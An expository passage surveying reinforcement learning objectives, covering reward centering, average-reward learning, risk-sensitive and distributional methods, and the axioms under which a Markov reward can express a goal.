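Even when escape is possible, agents often fail to find it. Wan and colleagues trained four algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without ever resetting the robot. In one task, a humanoid had to stand up from lying down, but under one of the algorithms it stayed in the same low position for long periods. Adding random resets, with a probability of at most 1 in 100 per step, roughly tripled the best algorithm's margin over random behaviour on that task. In another task, a swimming robot's angle drifted from 0 to −50 radians, so the network kept receiving values it had not been trained on. Wrapping the angle to the range from −π to π, which does not affect the robot's movement, made three of the four algorithms perform several times better.

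### Reward centering

An agent that learns discounted values at a high γ has to learn a large amount common to all the values, even though only the differences between them matter when choosing actions. In the three-state loop at γ = 0.99, every value is about 100 and the values differ by at most about 2, so a 2% error in one estimate can hide the differences.

The remedy that Naik and colleagues proposed in 2024 is to subtract an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from every reward and otherwise leave the discounted method as it was:

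V(s) ← V(s) + α[R − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Subtracting an estimate R̄ of the average reward from each reward removes the term r/(1 − γ) from the values. The simplest estimate is a running average of the rewards, but that measures the average reward of the policy the agent is following, and Q-learning learns about a different policy. The more general method therefore adds a small fraction of the TD error to R̄ at each update.

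One test was a queueing task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8, knowing how many servers are free. The typical size of the learned values was:

| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

Without centering, the values should have grown about tenfold between the last two rows, but they grew only about fivefold, which suggests that they were still increasing when training stopped. The agent's performance also got worse as γ approached 1, which didn't happen with centering. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward. Yet adding constants between −8 and 8 greatly changed how ordinary Q-learning performed, while it had almost no effect on the centered version.

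Wan and colleagues tested centering on 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games, and found that it improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm they tried. Average gains on the robot tasks, measured relative to random behaviour, ranged from 9% to 158% depending on the algorithm. The 158% comes almost entirely from a 2,273% gain on the swimming robot, and the same algorithm gained about 7% on average over the other 14 tasks. Performance still fell at large γ, unlike in the smaller tests of 2024, but much less sharply than without centering.

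Centering can remove the incentive to finish an episodic task. For the robot in the maze, which gets −1 per step, it makes every reward 0, so wandering forever becomes as good as leaving. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, adapt the approach to such tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) shows that the TD-error estimate of the average reward can become unstable in deeper networks, and proposes a different update that reduces the instability. In *ReBound* (2026), centering helps stabilise a driving agent that learns without treating a collision as the end of the task.

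### Learning average reward with discounted methods

Since (1 − γ) times the discounted value tends to the average reward as γ approaches 1, a discounted algorithm should be able to find the best average reward if γ changes suitably during training. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo et al., 2026) proves that ordinary Q-learning does so with the right schedules for its discount factor and step sizes. Halving the error in the estimated average takes about 8 times as much data, compared with 32 times under the previous guarantee for this kind of method. Finding a policy that comes close to the best average is harder. Halving the gap between the policy's average reward and the best takes about 32 times as much data, although a more elaborate method from 2025 needs only about 4 times as much. The proof for Q-learning assumes a weakly communicating environment and a simulator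 that can try every action in every state.

Learning differential values directly is awkward because their Bellman equation has many solutions. Adding 5 to every state's value leaves the equation true, so the update can't be a contraction, the property that guarantees a unique solution in the discounted case. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) restores uniqueness by requiring the values to average zero over the states that the policy visits. Its algorithm evaluates a fixed policy using two independent runs, and another version needs only one. The data needed grows with the square of a measure of the problem's difficulty, as in the discounted case, while most earlier guarantees required data that grew with the fourth power.

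## What taking the expected value leaves out

Discounted return and average reward treat time differently, but both score a policy by an expected value, so only the mean return counts. A policy that always returns 10 has the same J as one that returns 0 or 20 with equal chance, or one that returns 1,000 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. An agent that maximises J is risk-neutral, meaning that it never accepts a lower mean return in exchange for more predictable returns.

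A risk-neutral agent can still be careful, because disasters lower the mean. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a robot that earns 100 per delivery and loses 1 per step. The short route takes 10 steps, but each trip has a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The expected reward for a single trip is 0.99 × 90, or about 89, on the short route and 80 on the safe one, so comparing single trips favours the route that eventually destroys the robot. The mistake is looking only one trip ahead. Over its whole life, a robot on the short route earns 89.1/0.01 = 8,910 on average, and a robot on the safe route earns more than that within 112 trips, so the expected total over a long enough run already favours the safe route.

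### A bet that multiplies wealth

Peters and Gell-Mann introduced a better test, a repeated bet, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014). An agent starts with 100 and stakes everything on a fair coin in every round. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so an agent with equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round (the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949).

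| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of having more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 10²³ | about 10⁻²¹ | 0.01% |

A few extremely lucky runs account for nearly all of the mean. When *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) simulated ten agents for 1,000 rounds, all ten ended with almost nothing.

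If the agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake, and its reward is the change in its wealth, staking everything gives the highest J. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with PPO staked less than that but still lost money over time. Switching to average reward doesn't help, because that objective also takes an expected value before comparing policies. The underlying problem is that the bet is not ergodic, meaning that the average over many runs at one moment differs from the average over time in a single long run.

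Maximising the mean is sometimes the right choice. A company that owns a million independent gamblers, each playing ten rounds, can expect to collect about 163 for every 100 it puts in, even though the median gambler ends with 59. For a single agent that can't pool its results with others, the median is usually a better guide.

### The logarithm as a reward

Making the reward for each round the change in the logarithm of wealth fixes the problem. Staking everything then gives a reward of log 1.5 = 0.405 for a head and log 0.6 = −0.511 for a tail. The average is −0.053, which is worse than the 0 from not betting. The best plan is to stake a quarter of one's wealth each time. A head then multiplies wealth by 1.125 and a tail by 0.9, so typical wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. After 1,000 rounds, the median agent has nearly 50,000.

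This works because the rewards add up to the log of final wealth minus the log of starting wealth. Over a long run, the average change in log wealth approaches its expected value, so the policy with the highest expected reward almost certainly makes wealth grow fastest.

The repair keeps the expected sum of rewards and changes only the reward. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), which defends the focus on growth over time, also concedes that when gains multiply, maximising long-run growth amounts to maximising expected logarithmic utility. So the bet is a good argument against using money as the reward, but a weak one against J.

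The designer does have to know how gains accumulate. If the coin paid +50 or −40 regardless of current wealth, an agent that could go into debt would gain about 5 a round in the long run, and money would be the right reward. People seem to make a similar adjustment. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports an experiment that compared bets whose gains add with bets whose gains multiply. Participants were more averse to risk when gains multiplied, and their choices were close to those that maximise long-run growth.

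When nobody knows how gains accumulate, an agent can try to learn a suitable transformation from its own returns. Baumann and colleagues describe a method that does this, and PPO learns to win the coin game with it. They also describe two alternatives, one that adds an estimate of long-run growth to the objective and one that makes the agent face the same choice many times within an episode. Researchers have so far tried all three only on fairly simple tasks.

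### When the best action depends on the past

In another example, from Bowling and colleagues, changing the reward is not enough. A coin flip gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then picks a second reward of 0 or 1. The score is the mean of the total reward minus λ times the variance of that total.

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
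| Always pick 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25λ | 0.75 |
| Always pick 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25λ | −0.25 |
| Pick the opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the same as the coin | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ | −2 |

Above λ = 2, the best policy is to pick the opposite of what the coin paid. If the agent's state after the toss doesn't record the result, a Markov reward gives each pick the same value whatever the coin paid, because the reward depends only on the latest step. If one pick has a higher value than the other, the agent should always choose it. If the two values are equal, all four policies tie. No Markov reward over these states can therefore single out the best policy.

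Maximising the expected total reward minus λ times its variance is arguably a strange goal. When λ is above 2, this score favours a certain total of 1 over an equal chance of 1 or 2, although the second option is never worse. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that penalising variance can lead a decision-maker who has been lucky early on to seek losses later.

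But sensible goals can also require memory. Suppose the agent needs a total of at least 2. After the coin pays 0 or 1, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal chance. If the coin paid 1, the guaranteed 1 is enough. If it paid 0, only the gamble can reach 2. An agent that remembers the coin can succeed 75% of the time, while an agent that doesn't succeeds 50% of the time whichever option it chooses.

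### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible return is, instead of only the mean. In its version of the Bellman equation, the return from a state has the same distribution as R₁ + γG₁, where G₁ is the return from the next state. For example, if the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the return from the next state is 0 or 10 with equal chance, the return from the present state is 1 or 10 with equal chance. The number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so practical methods summarise each distribution with a fixed number of points. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the resulting error grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

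Given the distribution of returns, one can score a policy by something other than its mean. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Suppose a risky policy returns 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, while a safe policy always returns 5. The risky policy has the higher mean, 9, but it averages 0 in its worst 10% of cases, so CVaR at the 10% level favours the safe policy. At the 20% level the two tie, because half of the risky policy's worst cases return 0 and half return 10.

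Finding the policy with the best score is harder than scoring a given policy. Dynamic programming works backwards, so it has to choose an action in each state without knowing what rewards the agent has already collected. This is reliable only if those rewards never change which option is better. When the goal is to reach a total of 2, the better option depends on whether the agent already has 1.

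Marthe and colleagues prove that, in tasks of fixed length without a discount, dynamic programming over the original states can exactly optimise only two kinds of continuous score. One is the mean. The other is exponential utility:

(1/λ) × log E[exp(λG)]

The exponential utility score of a random total reward R is (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], and a negative λ makes it averse to risk. If the agent has already collected c, every option's score rises by exactly c, so the ranking stays the same. When the horizon is finite and rewards are undiscounted, dynamic programming can exactly optimize only the expected total reward and scores of this exponential kind. Learning the whole distribution of rewards doesn't add to that list. Marthe and colleagues conclude that the practical success of distributional methods must have another source, such as more stable learning with neural networks.

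Attempts to get around this for CVaR have had problems. A 2015 method by Chow and colleagues tracks a risk level that changes from step to step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example where the method chooses an action it values at 100 but whose true CVaR is 0, and shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large. In an example from *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), a policy that was best for three different starting risk levels would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same risk level.

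### Adding the running total to the state

A more reliable remedy is to include the rewards collected so far in the state. In the task of reaching 2, the state after the toss then shows whether the agent has 0 or 1. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for finishing with at least 2, solving the ordinary Bellman equations gives the policy that succeeds 75% of the time.

The same method works for any expected utility, which is the expected value of some function f of the total. The reward at each step is the change in f. Without a discount, these rewards add up to f of the final total minus f of the starting total, just as they did for log wealth. The state generally has to include the running total, though the betting agent didn't need its wealth there because staking a given fraction changes log wealth by the same amounts however rich it is. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing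 Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total "stock" and prove that no choice of reward makes the method work for a score that isn't an expected utility, even with the total in the state.

CVaR and the variance penalty aren't expected utilities, but an extra search can handle both. For CVaR at level τ, one fixes a target b and minimises the expected shortfall below it, which is an ordinary problem once the state includes the running total. The best CVaR is then the highest value, over all targets, of

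b − (1/τ) × (expected shortfall below b)

For the risky policy at the 20% level, the best target is 10. The expected shortfall is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, as before.

In *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, Xia and Yu (2025) handle variance by guessing the mean, y, and maximising the expected value of G − λ(G − y)². They then replace y with the new policy's mean and repeat. In general this finds only a local optimum, as the coin example shows. At λ = 3, starting from y = 1 gives the policy of picking the opposite of the coin, which scores 1. Starting from y = 1.5 gives the policy of always picking 1. Its mean is also 1.5, so the method stops there, with a score of 0.75.

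No method is likely to be fast on every such problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that even deciding whether some policy has zero variance is NP-hard, because the question can encode the problem of whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Adding the running total also makes the problem larger. For example, 100 states and 1,000 possible totals give 100,000 combinations.

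Ávila Pires and colleagues combine the running total with distributional methods. In undiscounted tasks of fixed length, this can optimise any expected utility and some other scores, such as one that is 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. With a discount and no fixed end, their guarantees cover fewer scores, and it is still unknown exactly which scores dynamic programming can optimise.

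They also trained neural networks on this principle. One agent learned to produce whatever return the researchers requested, which they entered as the starting value of the running total. When they requested a return of 5 in a small grid world, the agent produced 4.98 on average. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites this work as a way to express goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

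In another grid, the agent could go to a safe exit with a reward of 1 or a risky exit with a reward of 3, but the squares around the risky exit gave a reward of -2 half the time. The same trained agent chose the safe exit when the researchers asked for a high CVaR at a low level, and chose the risky exit more often as they raised the level. Errors in its estimates sometimes made it wander at random and collect nothing.

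In the video game Pong, the agent averaged −2.06 when asked for a discounted score of −2, but only 2.26 when asked for 4, probably because the training data contained too few high scores. The researchers also had to shorten each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. At γ = 0.997 and 15 actions a second, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted return by only about 0.32, so later play would have had little effect on whether the agent met the request.

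## Which goals a sum of rewards can express

In 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) places this reward hypothesis at the centre of current reinforcement learning theory. However, an agent can sensibly have the goal of reaching a total of at least 2, and a Markov reward can express that goal only if the state includes the running total.

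Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, reads the hypothesis mainly as advice to concentrate on problems with a single objective, because the field will progress fastest that way. A narrower reading is that one reward function is enough for any problem we might want an agent to solve. Unlike the advice, this claim can be settled by proof, and Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which it holds.

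### Goals as preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between probability distributions over histories, since chance plays a part. Suppose the can-collecting robot's day might end with two cans, one can or a flat battery. Its designer has to decide whether two cans are better than one, and whether one can for certain is better than a 90% chance of two cans and a 10% chance of a flat battery. The goal is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the distributions that the robot can bring about.

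Someone with this goal prefers policy A to policy B if, from some step onwards, they always prefer the histories A has produced so far to those B has produced. A reward function expresses the goal if it ranks every pair of policies the same way. The discount may vary with the latest transition (an observation and action), so the definition covers discounted, episodic and average reward.

Four of the conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. For any distributions A, B and C:

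- Completeness: either A is better than B, or B is better than A, or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that what happens otherwise is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

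For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot works today. A designer who prefers two cans to one should also prefer "two cans on heads, nothing on tails" to "one can on heads, nothing on tails". Tails leads to the same result either way, so by independence it shouldn't affect the choice.

Continuity makes it possible to assign numbers to preferences. For example, two cans could have a utility of 1 and a flat battery a utility of 0. If the designer is then indifferent between one can for certain and an 80% chance of two cans with a 20% chance of a flat battery, one can has a utility of 0.8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they rank all the distributions by the expected value of some utility function u. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

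### Why four axioms are not enough

Utility belongs to a whole history, whereas rewards arrive one step at a time. To get from one to the other, we can make the reward at each step equal to the change in utility. If h is the history so far and t is the next transition, then

reward = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t means h followed by t. If we set the utility of the empty history at 0, the rewards add up to the utility of the final history. The four axioms therefore already guarantee that a goal is an expected sum of rewards.

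However, these rewards can depend on everything that has happened. Suppose a hospital robot has to give a patient exactly one dose of a drug, and the utilities are 0 for no dose, 1 for one dose and −5 for two. The first dose earns 1 and the second earns −6, although the robot does the same thing both times. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward in general requires remembering the complete history, which may be more than any real agent or observer can do.

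### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward requires a further axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns how adding a step before two futures changes how strongly someone prefers one to the other.

Comparisons between mixtures can show how strong a preference is. If someone prefers A to B as much as they prefer C to D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), which rearranges to u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). So they are indifferent between a fair coin toss for A or D and a fair coin toss for B or C. With uneven odds, the same method can show that one preference is, say, half as strong as another.

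The axiom is that putting a transition t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. In terms of mixtures, these two must be equally good:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) = 1, the odds are even, so someone with an equal chance of getting A or B doesn't mind which one follows the extra step, even if A is much better.

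With a discount, let u(A) = 10, u(B) = 4 and γ(t) = 0.5, and let t be worth 1 on its own. Then u(t·A) = 1 + 5 = 6 and u(t·B) = 1 + 2 = 3, so putting t first halves the gap between A and B from 6 to 3. The first mixture is worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4 = 5.33, and the second is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10 = 5.33.

The reward formula follows in two lines. Let A be any history h, let B be the empty history, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The two mixtures have equal utility, so

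[u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0]/(1 + γ(t)) = [r(t) + γ(t)u(h)]/(1 + γ(t))

and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this repeatedly to three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Conversely, preferences based on any such sum satisfy all five axioms. A goal therefore has a Markov reward exactly when it satisfies the five axioms.

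Bowling and colleagues also show how to recover the reward and the discount from someone's preferences. If a transition t is worth u(t) when it happens once and u(t·t) in total when it happens twice in a row, its discount is γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. A transition worth 2 once and 3 in total for two in a row therefore has a discount of 0.5. For the hospital robot, one dose is worth 1 and two in a row are worth −5 in total, which would require a discount of −6. No Markov reward can express that goal if the robot's observations don't show whether the patient has already had a dose.

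If discounts above 1 are allowed, the fifth axiom is equivalent to a condition Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed in 2022, that the past never changes the ranking of possible futures. The dose example violates this condition because giving a dose is better than giving none at first, but worse once a dose has been given.

### Whose goal it is

The theorem applies both to goals an agent holds itself and to goals a designer holds for it. If the goal is the agent's own, the preferences are over what the agent observes and does, so it can calculate the reward itself. If the goal is the designer's, the preferences are over what the designer observes, and the agent receives the reward as an additional signal.

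A reward can express more goals when its designer observes more than the agent does. Suppose a cleaning robot can't see under the sofa. Two histories may look the same to the robot even though the floor ends up clean in only one of them, so a reward based on the robot's observations can't differ between them. A designer who inspects the whole floor can reward the two histories differently. The five axioms then have to hold for the designer's observations instead of the robot's. Likewise, if a nurse keeps a record of doses and sends a hospital robot its rewards, a Markov reward over the nurse's observations is enough.

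### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways a designer might define a task for a learning agent: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. The rankings may leave some pairs undecided. For each kind of task, the researchers found cases that no Markov reward can express.

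In their main example, the agent has to take different actions in two states. In a slightly simplified version, Bob passes through a left room and then a right room, whatever he does. Alice wants him to take action 1 in one room and action 2 in the other, in either order. Suppose the left room gives a reward of 3 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, and the right room gives 2 for action 1 and 0 for action 2.

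| Left room | Right room | Acceptable to Alice | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Action 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Action 2 | Action 1 | Yes | 3 |
| Action 1 | Action 1 | No | 5 |
| Action 2 | Action 2 | No | 1 |

No other choice of rewards would work. Between them, the two acceptable policies collect each of the four possible rewards once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs always have the same total, here 6, so the acceptable policies can't each earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks the right room's rewards by the same factor for all four policies.

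Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom. After action 1 in the left room, Alice prefers action 2 in the right room, and after action 2 she prefers action 1. The axiom allows an earlier step to weaken or remove a preference between later steps, but not to reverse it. A sum of rewards also can't express "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

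In another of the 2021 examples, Alice cares about what Bob would do in a room he never enters. Two policies that differ only there produce the same histories, so no reward can separate them. Before introducing any axioms, Bowling and colleagues assume that policies matter only through the histories they produce, and this example breaks that assumption. Alice's demand is perhaps more about Bob's character than about his task.

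Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a given finite environment or shows that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, and uses linear programming to look for rewards that separate the two groups. A task can be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward expresses it in both.

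They used the algorithm to test how common the failures are, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was higher when those policies only had to beat the others than when they also had to tie with one another. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived examples. But people don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random, so the experiment can't show how often people's actual goals would be inexpressible.

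A second experiment used Q-learning in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. Alice accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. With a reward from the algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of them. Its behaviour was slightly different, on average over 50 runs, when it was trained with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

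A task that consists of one desired policy is much easier to express. A reward of 1 for taking that policy's action in each state, and 0 for any other action, makes the policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this standard too weak to be interesting. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. That seems right for robotics, although a designer who already knew the desired action in every state would have little need for reinforcement learning.

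### Limits on a second reward

Designers often want an agent to maximise one reward while keeping another above some limit. For example, a delivery company might want to maximise profit subject to a minimum safety score. Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained MDP. Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that such goals can violate the independence axiom.

An agent chooses L or R twice. Its total profit and safety score are:

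| History | Profit | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise expected profit while keeping expected safety at 0 or above. Let option A be an equal chance of RL and RR, and let option B be LL for certain. Then mix each of them equally with RR:

| Option | Expected profit | Expected safety | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
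| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the safety limit. But when each is mixed with RR, the mixture with B is better, because RR is safe enough to keep that mixture within the limit and B brings more profit.

Continuity fails too. Let the middle option be an equal chance of LR and RR, which is within the limit but earns no profit. A is better than this and LR is worse, so some mixture of A and LR should be exactly as good. But A has no safety to spare, so even a tiny chance of LR breaks the limit. (The published version uses RR in place of LR, which doesn't work, because RR is within the limit.)

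Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals also violate a weaker principle that is harder to reject than independence. Suppose the agent must do RR if a coin lands heads and may choose between A and B if it lands tails. Before the toss, B is the better plan for tails, because the safety of RR on heads offsets B's risk. Once the coin has landed tails, B breaks the limit, so the agent should choose A. What the agent should do after tails therefore depends on whether heads was possible earlier.

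This is a strange way to think about safety for one agent on one run. It makes more sense for a company with a thousand vehicles and a limit on their average, since about half of the vehicles will get heads.

Szepesvári shows why adding the two rewards doesn't solve the problem. In a simplified version of the example, an agent starts in a left room 80% of the time and in a right room otherwise, and only its next reward counts. In the left room, staying earns 0 in both profit and safety, while moving earns 1 in profit and −1 in safety. In the right room, the agent earns 1 in both. The best policy that keeps average safety at 0 or above is to move 25% of the time in the left room, which gives an average profit of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4. Always staying there gives only 0.2.

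If we add safety to profit with a weight of λ, moving from the left room is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The agent then always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, all policies are equally good, including the ones that break the limit. No weight makes moving 25% of the time the only best policy. The right probability of moving also depends on where the agent starts. If it started in the left room only 60% of the time, it should move two times out of three. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, so no ordinary MDP over the same states can express this goal.

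### Safety before everything else

Someone might instead want safety to take absolute priority, so that no profit justifies any additional risk. This goal violates continuity. Suppose a risky plan earns 1,000 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, while a safe plan earns 1. A penalty of about 10 million for a disaster makes the safe plan better. But if the chance of disaster is one in a billion, the same penalty lowers the risky plan's value by 0.01, and the agent takes the risk. However large the penalty is, the agent will still take a risk if it is small enough.

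*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1950s theorem that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers. The lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, by their first numbers and then by their second if the first are equal. For a single unacceptable outcome, two numbers are enough, one for the probability of safety and one for ordinary reward.

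Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounts, goals with absolute priorities still have a deterministic policy that depends only on the present state and is best from every starting state. They attribute this difference from constrained goals to independence, which absolute priorities satisfy and constraints don't.

They concede that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon. An agent that put safety strictly before profit would accept any loss of profit to reduce a risk from one in a billion to one in two billion, and would consider profit only when two plans were exactly equally safe. In a known finite environment, a large enough penalty leads to the same best policy, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare.

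### Several rewards at once

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as a goal combining several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express a goal that gives one reward absolute priority over another, imposes constraints, counts how many targets a policy meets, or maximises the lowest expected total.

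In an example of the last of these, one policy gives 4 to the first of two people and nothing to the second, another does the reverse, and a third tosses a coin at the start to choose between them. The lowest expected total is 0 for the first two policies and 2 for the third, so the third is best. If the two people's expected totals are instead added with weights v and w, the three policies score 4v, 4w and 2v + 2w. The third score is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

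After the coin toss, one person still gets everything. A designer who wants both people to end up with something on every run can instead maximise the expected value of the lower actual total. This goal is an ordinary expected utility, and the designer can express it as a sum of rewards by including both running totals in the state and rewarding each increase in the lower one. Maximising the lower expected total violates independence, so no enlargement of the state lets a sum of rewards express that goal.

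In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that agents should receive a list of rewards instead of a single number. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods for special cases, such as multiple objectives, don't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single number is the special case, since it is a list of length one.

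They also point out that animals pursue food, water, safety and company, and that the value of food relative to water changes with hunger and thirst. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a single reward can depend on a state that includes hunger and thirst. Their practical arguments are better. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its users' priorities change, and can explain which trade-off led to a bad decision. But these are reasons to keep the rewards separate even when a weighted sum would express the goal.

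### Goals about what is possible

Skalse and Abate also describe what they call modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which requires the agent to keep the ability to go back but not to use it.

In any known environment, a designer can express this goal by penalising every state from which there is no way back, but no ordinary reward works in all environments. Suppose the agent goes through a door that locks behind it in one building and stays open in another. Its history may be the same in both buildings, but it has failed only in the one where the door locked. The goal is therefore not a preference over histories, which Bowling and colleagues' theorem assumes as its starting point.

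Skalse and Abate think that expressing the task separately for each environment isn't good enough, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, which reinforcement learning is largely meant to make unnecessary. They suggest that modal tasks could make agents safer when a simulation differs from the real world. An agent that stays away from states close to danger has some margin for error if the simulation underestimates the risk.

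### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness, the first axiom on the list, is arguably the easiest to doubt. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values such as justice and happiness, which may have no common measure. They also mention Robert Aumann, who in 1962 developed a version of utility theory without completeness.

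Someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Suppose they can't decide between a career in music and one in law. If they were exactly indifferent, an extra £10 a year in law would make them choose it. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that the two careers are neither equal nor ranked for them. A reward function can't represent this, because it would have to assign each career a number, making one better or the two equal.

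How serious this is depends on what we require of the reward. Abel and colleagues (2021) count a reward as expressing a partial ranking if it is consistent with all the comparisons Alice has made, however it ranks the remaining pairs. By that standard, an incomplete goal can still have a suitable reward. But the agent will then act on comparisons that Alice never made, and someone who thinks that justice and happiness are incomparable may object to that.

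### Two replies to the counterexamples

A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that the state left out relevant history. If the hospital robot's state includes the number of doses so far, or Bob's state in the right room includes what he did in the left one, a Markov reward is enough. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes a similar approach, starting with axioms for preferences over full histories and then reducing the history to a smaller state.

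| Goal | What it violates | Does a larger state help? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one dose | Fifth axiom | Yes, with a count of doses |
| Different actions in two rooms | Fifth axiom | Yes, with the earlier action |
| Always able to return | Goals are about histories | Yes, if it shows where return is possible |
| Limit on an expected total | Independence and continuity | No |
| Safety before everything else | Continuity | No |
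| Incomparable values | Completeness | No |

In the worst case, this reply requires the state to contain the entire history. The hypothesis then adds little to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem beyond splitting the utility into rewards over time.

The other reply is that a preference violating the axioms isn't a rational goal. Bowling and colleagues give a version of this reply to the well-known evidence that people's choices violate expected utility theory. They argue that how people behave while pursuing a goal is separate from the goal itself.

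If this reply were used against every counterexample, the hypothesis would be true by definition, since "goal" would just mean a preference that a sum of rewards can express. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by stating the conditions under which the hypothesis holds and leaving open whether all goals meet them.

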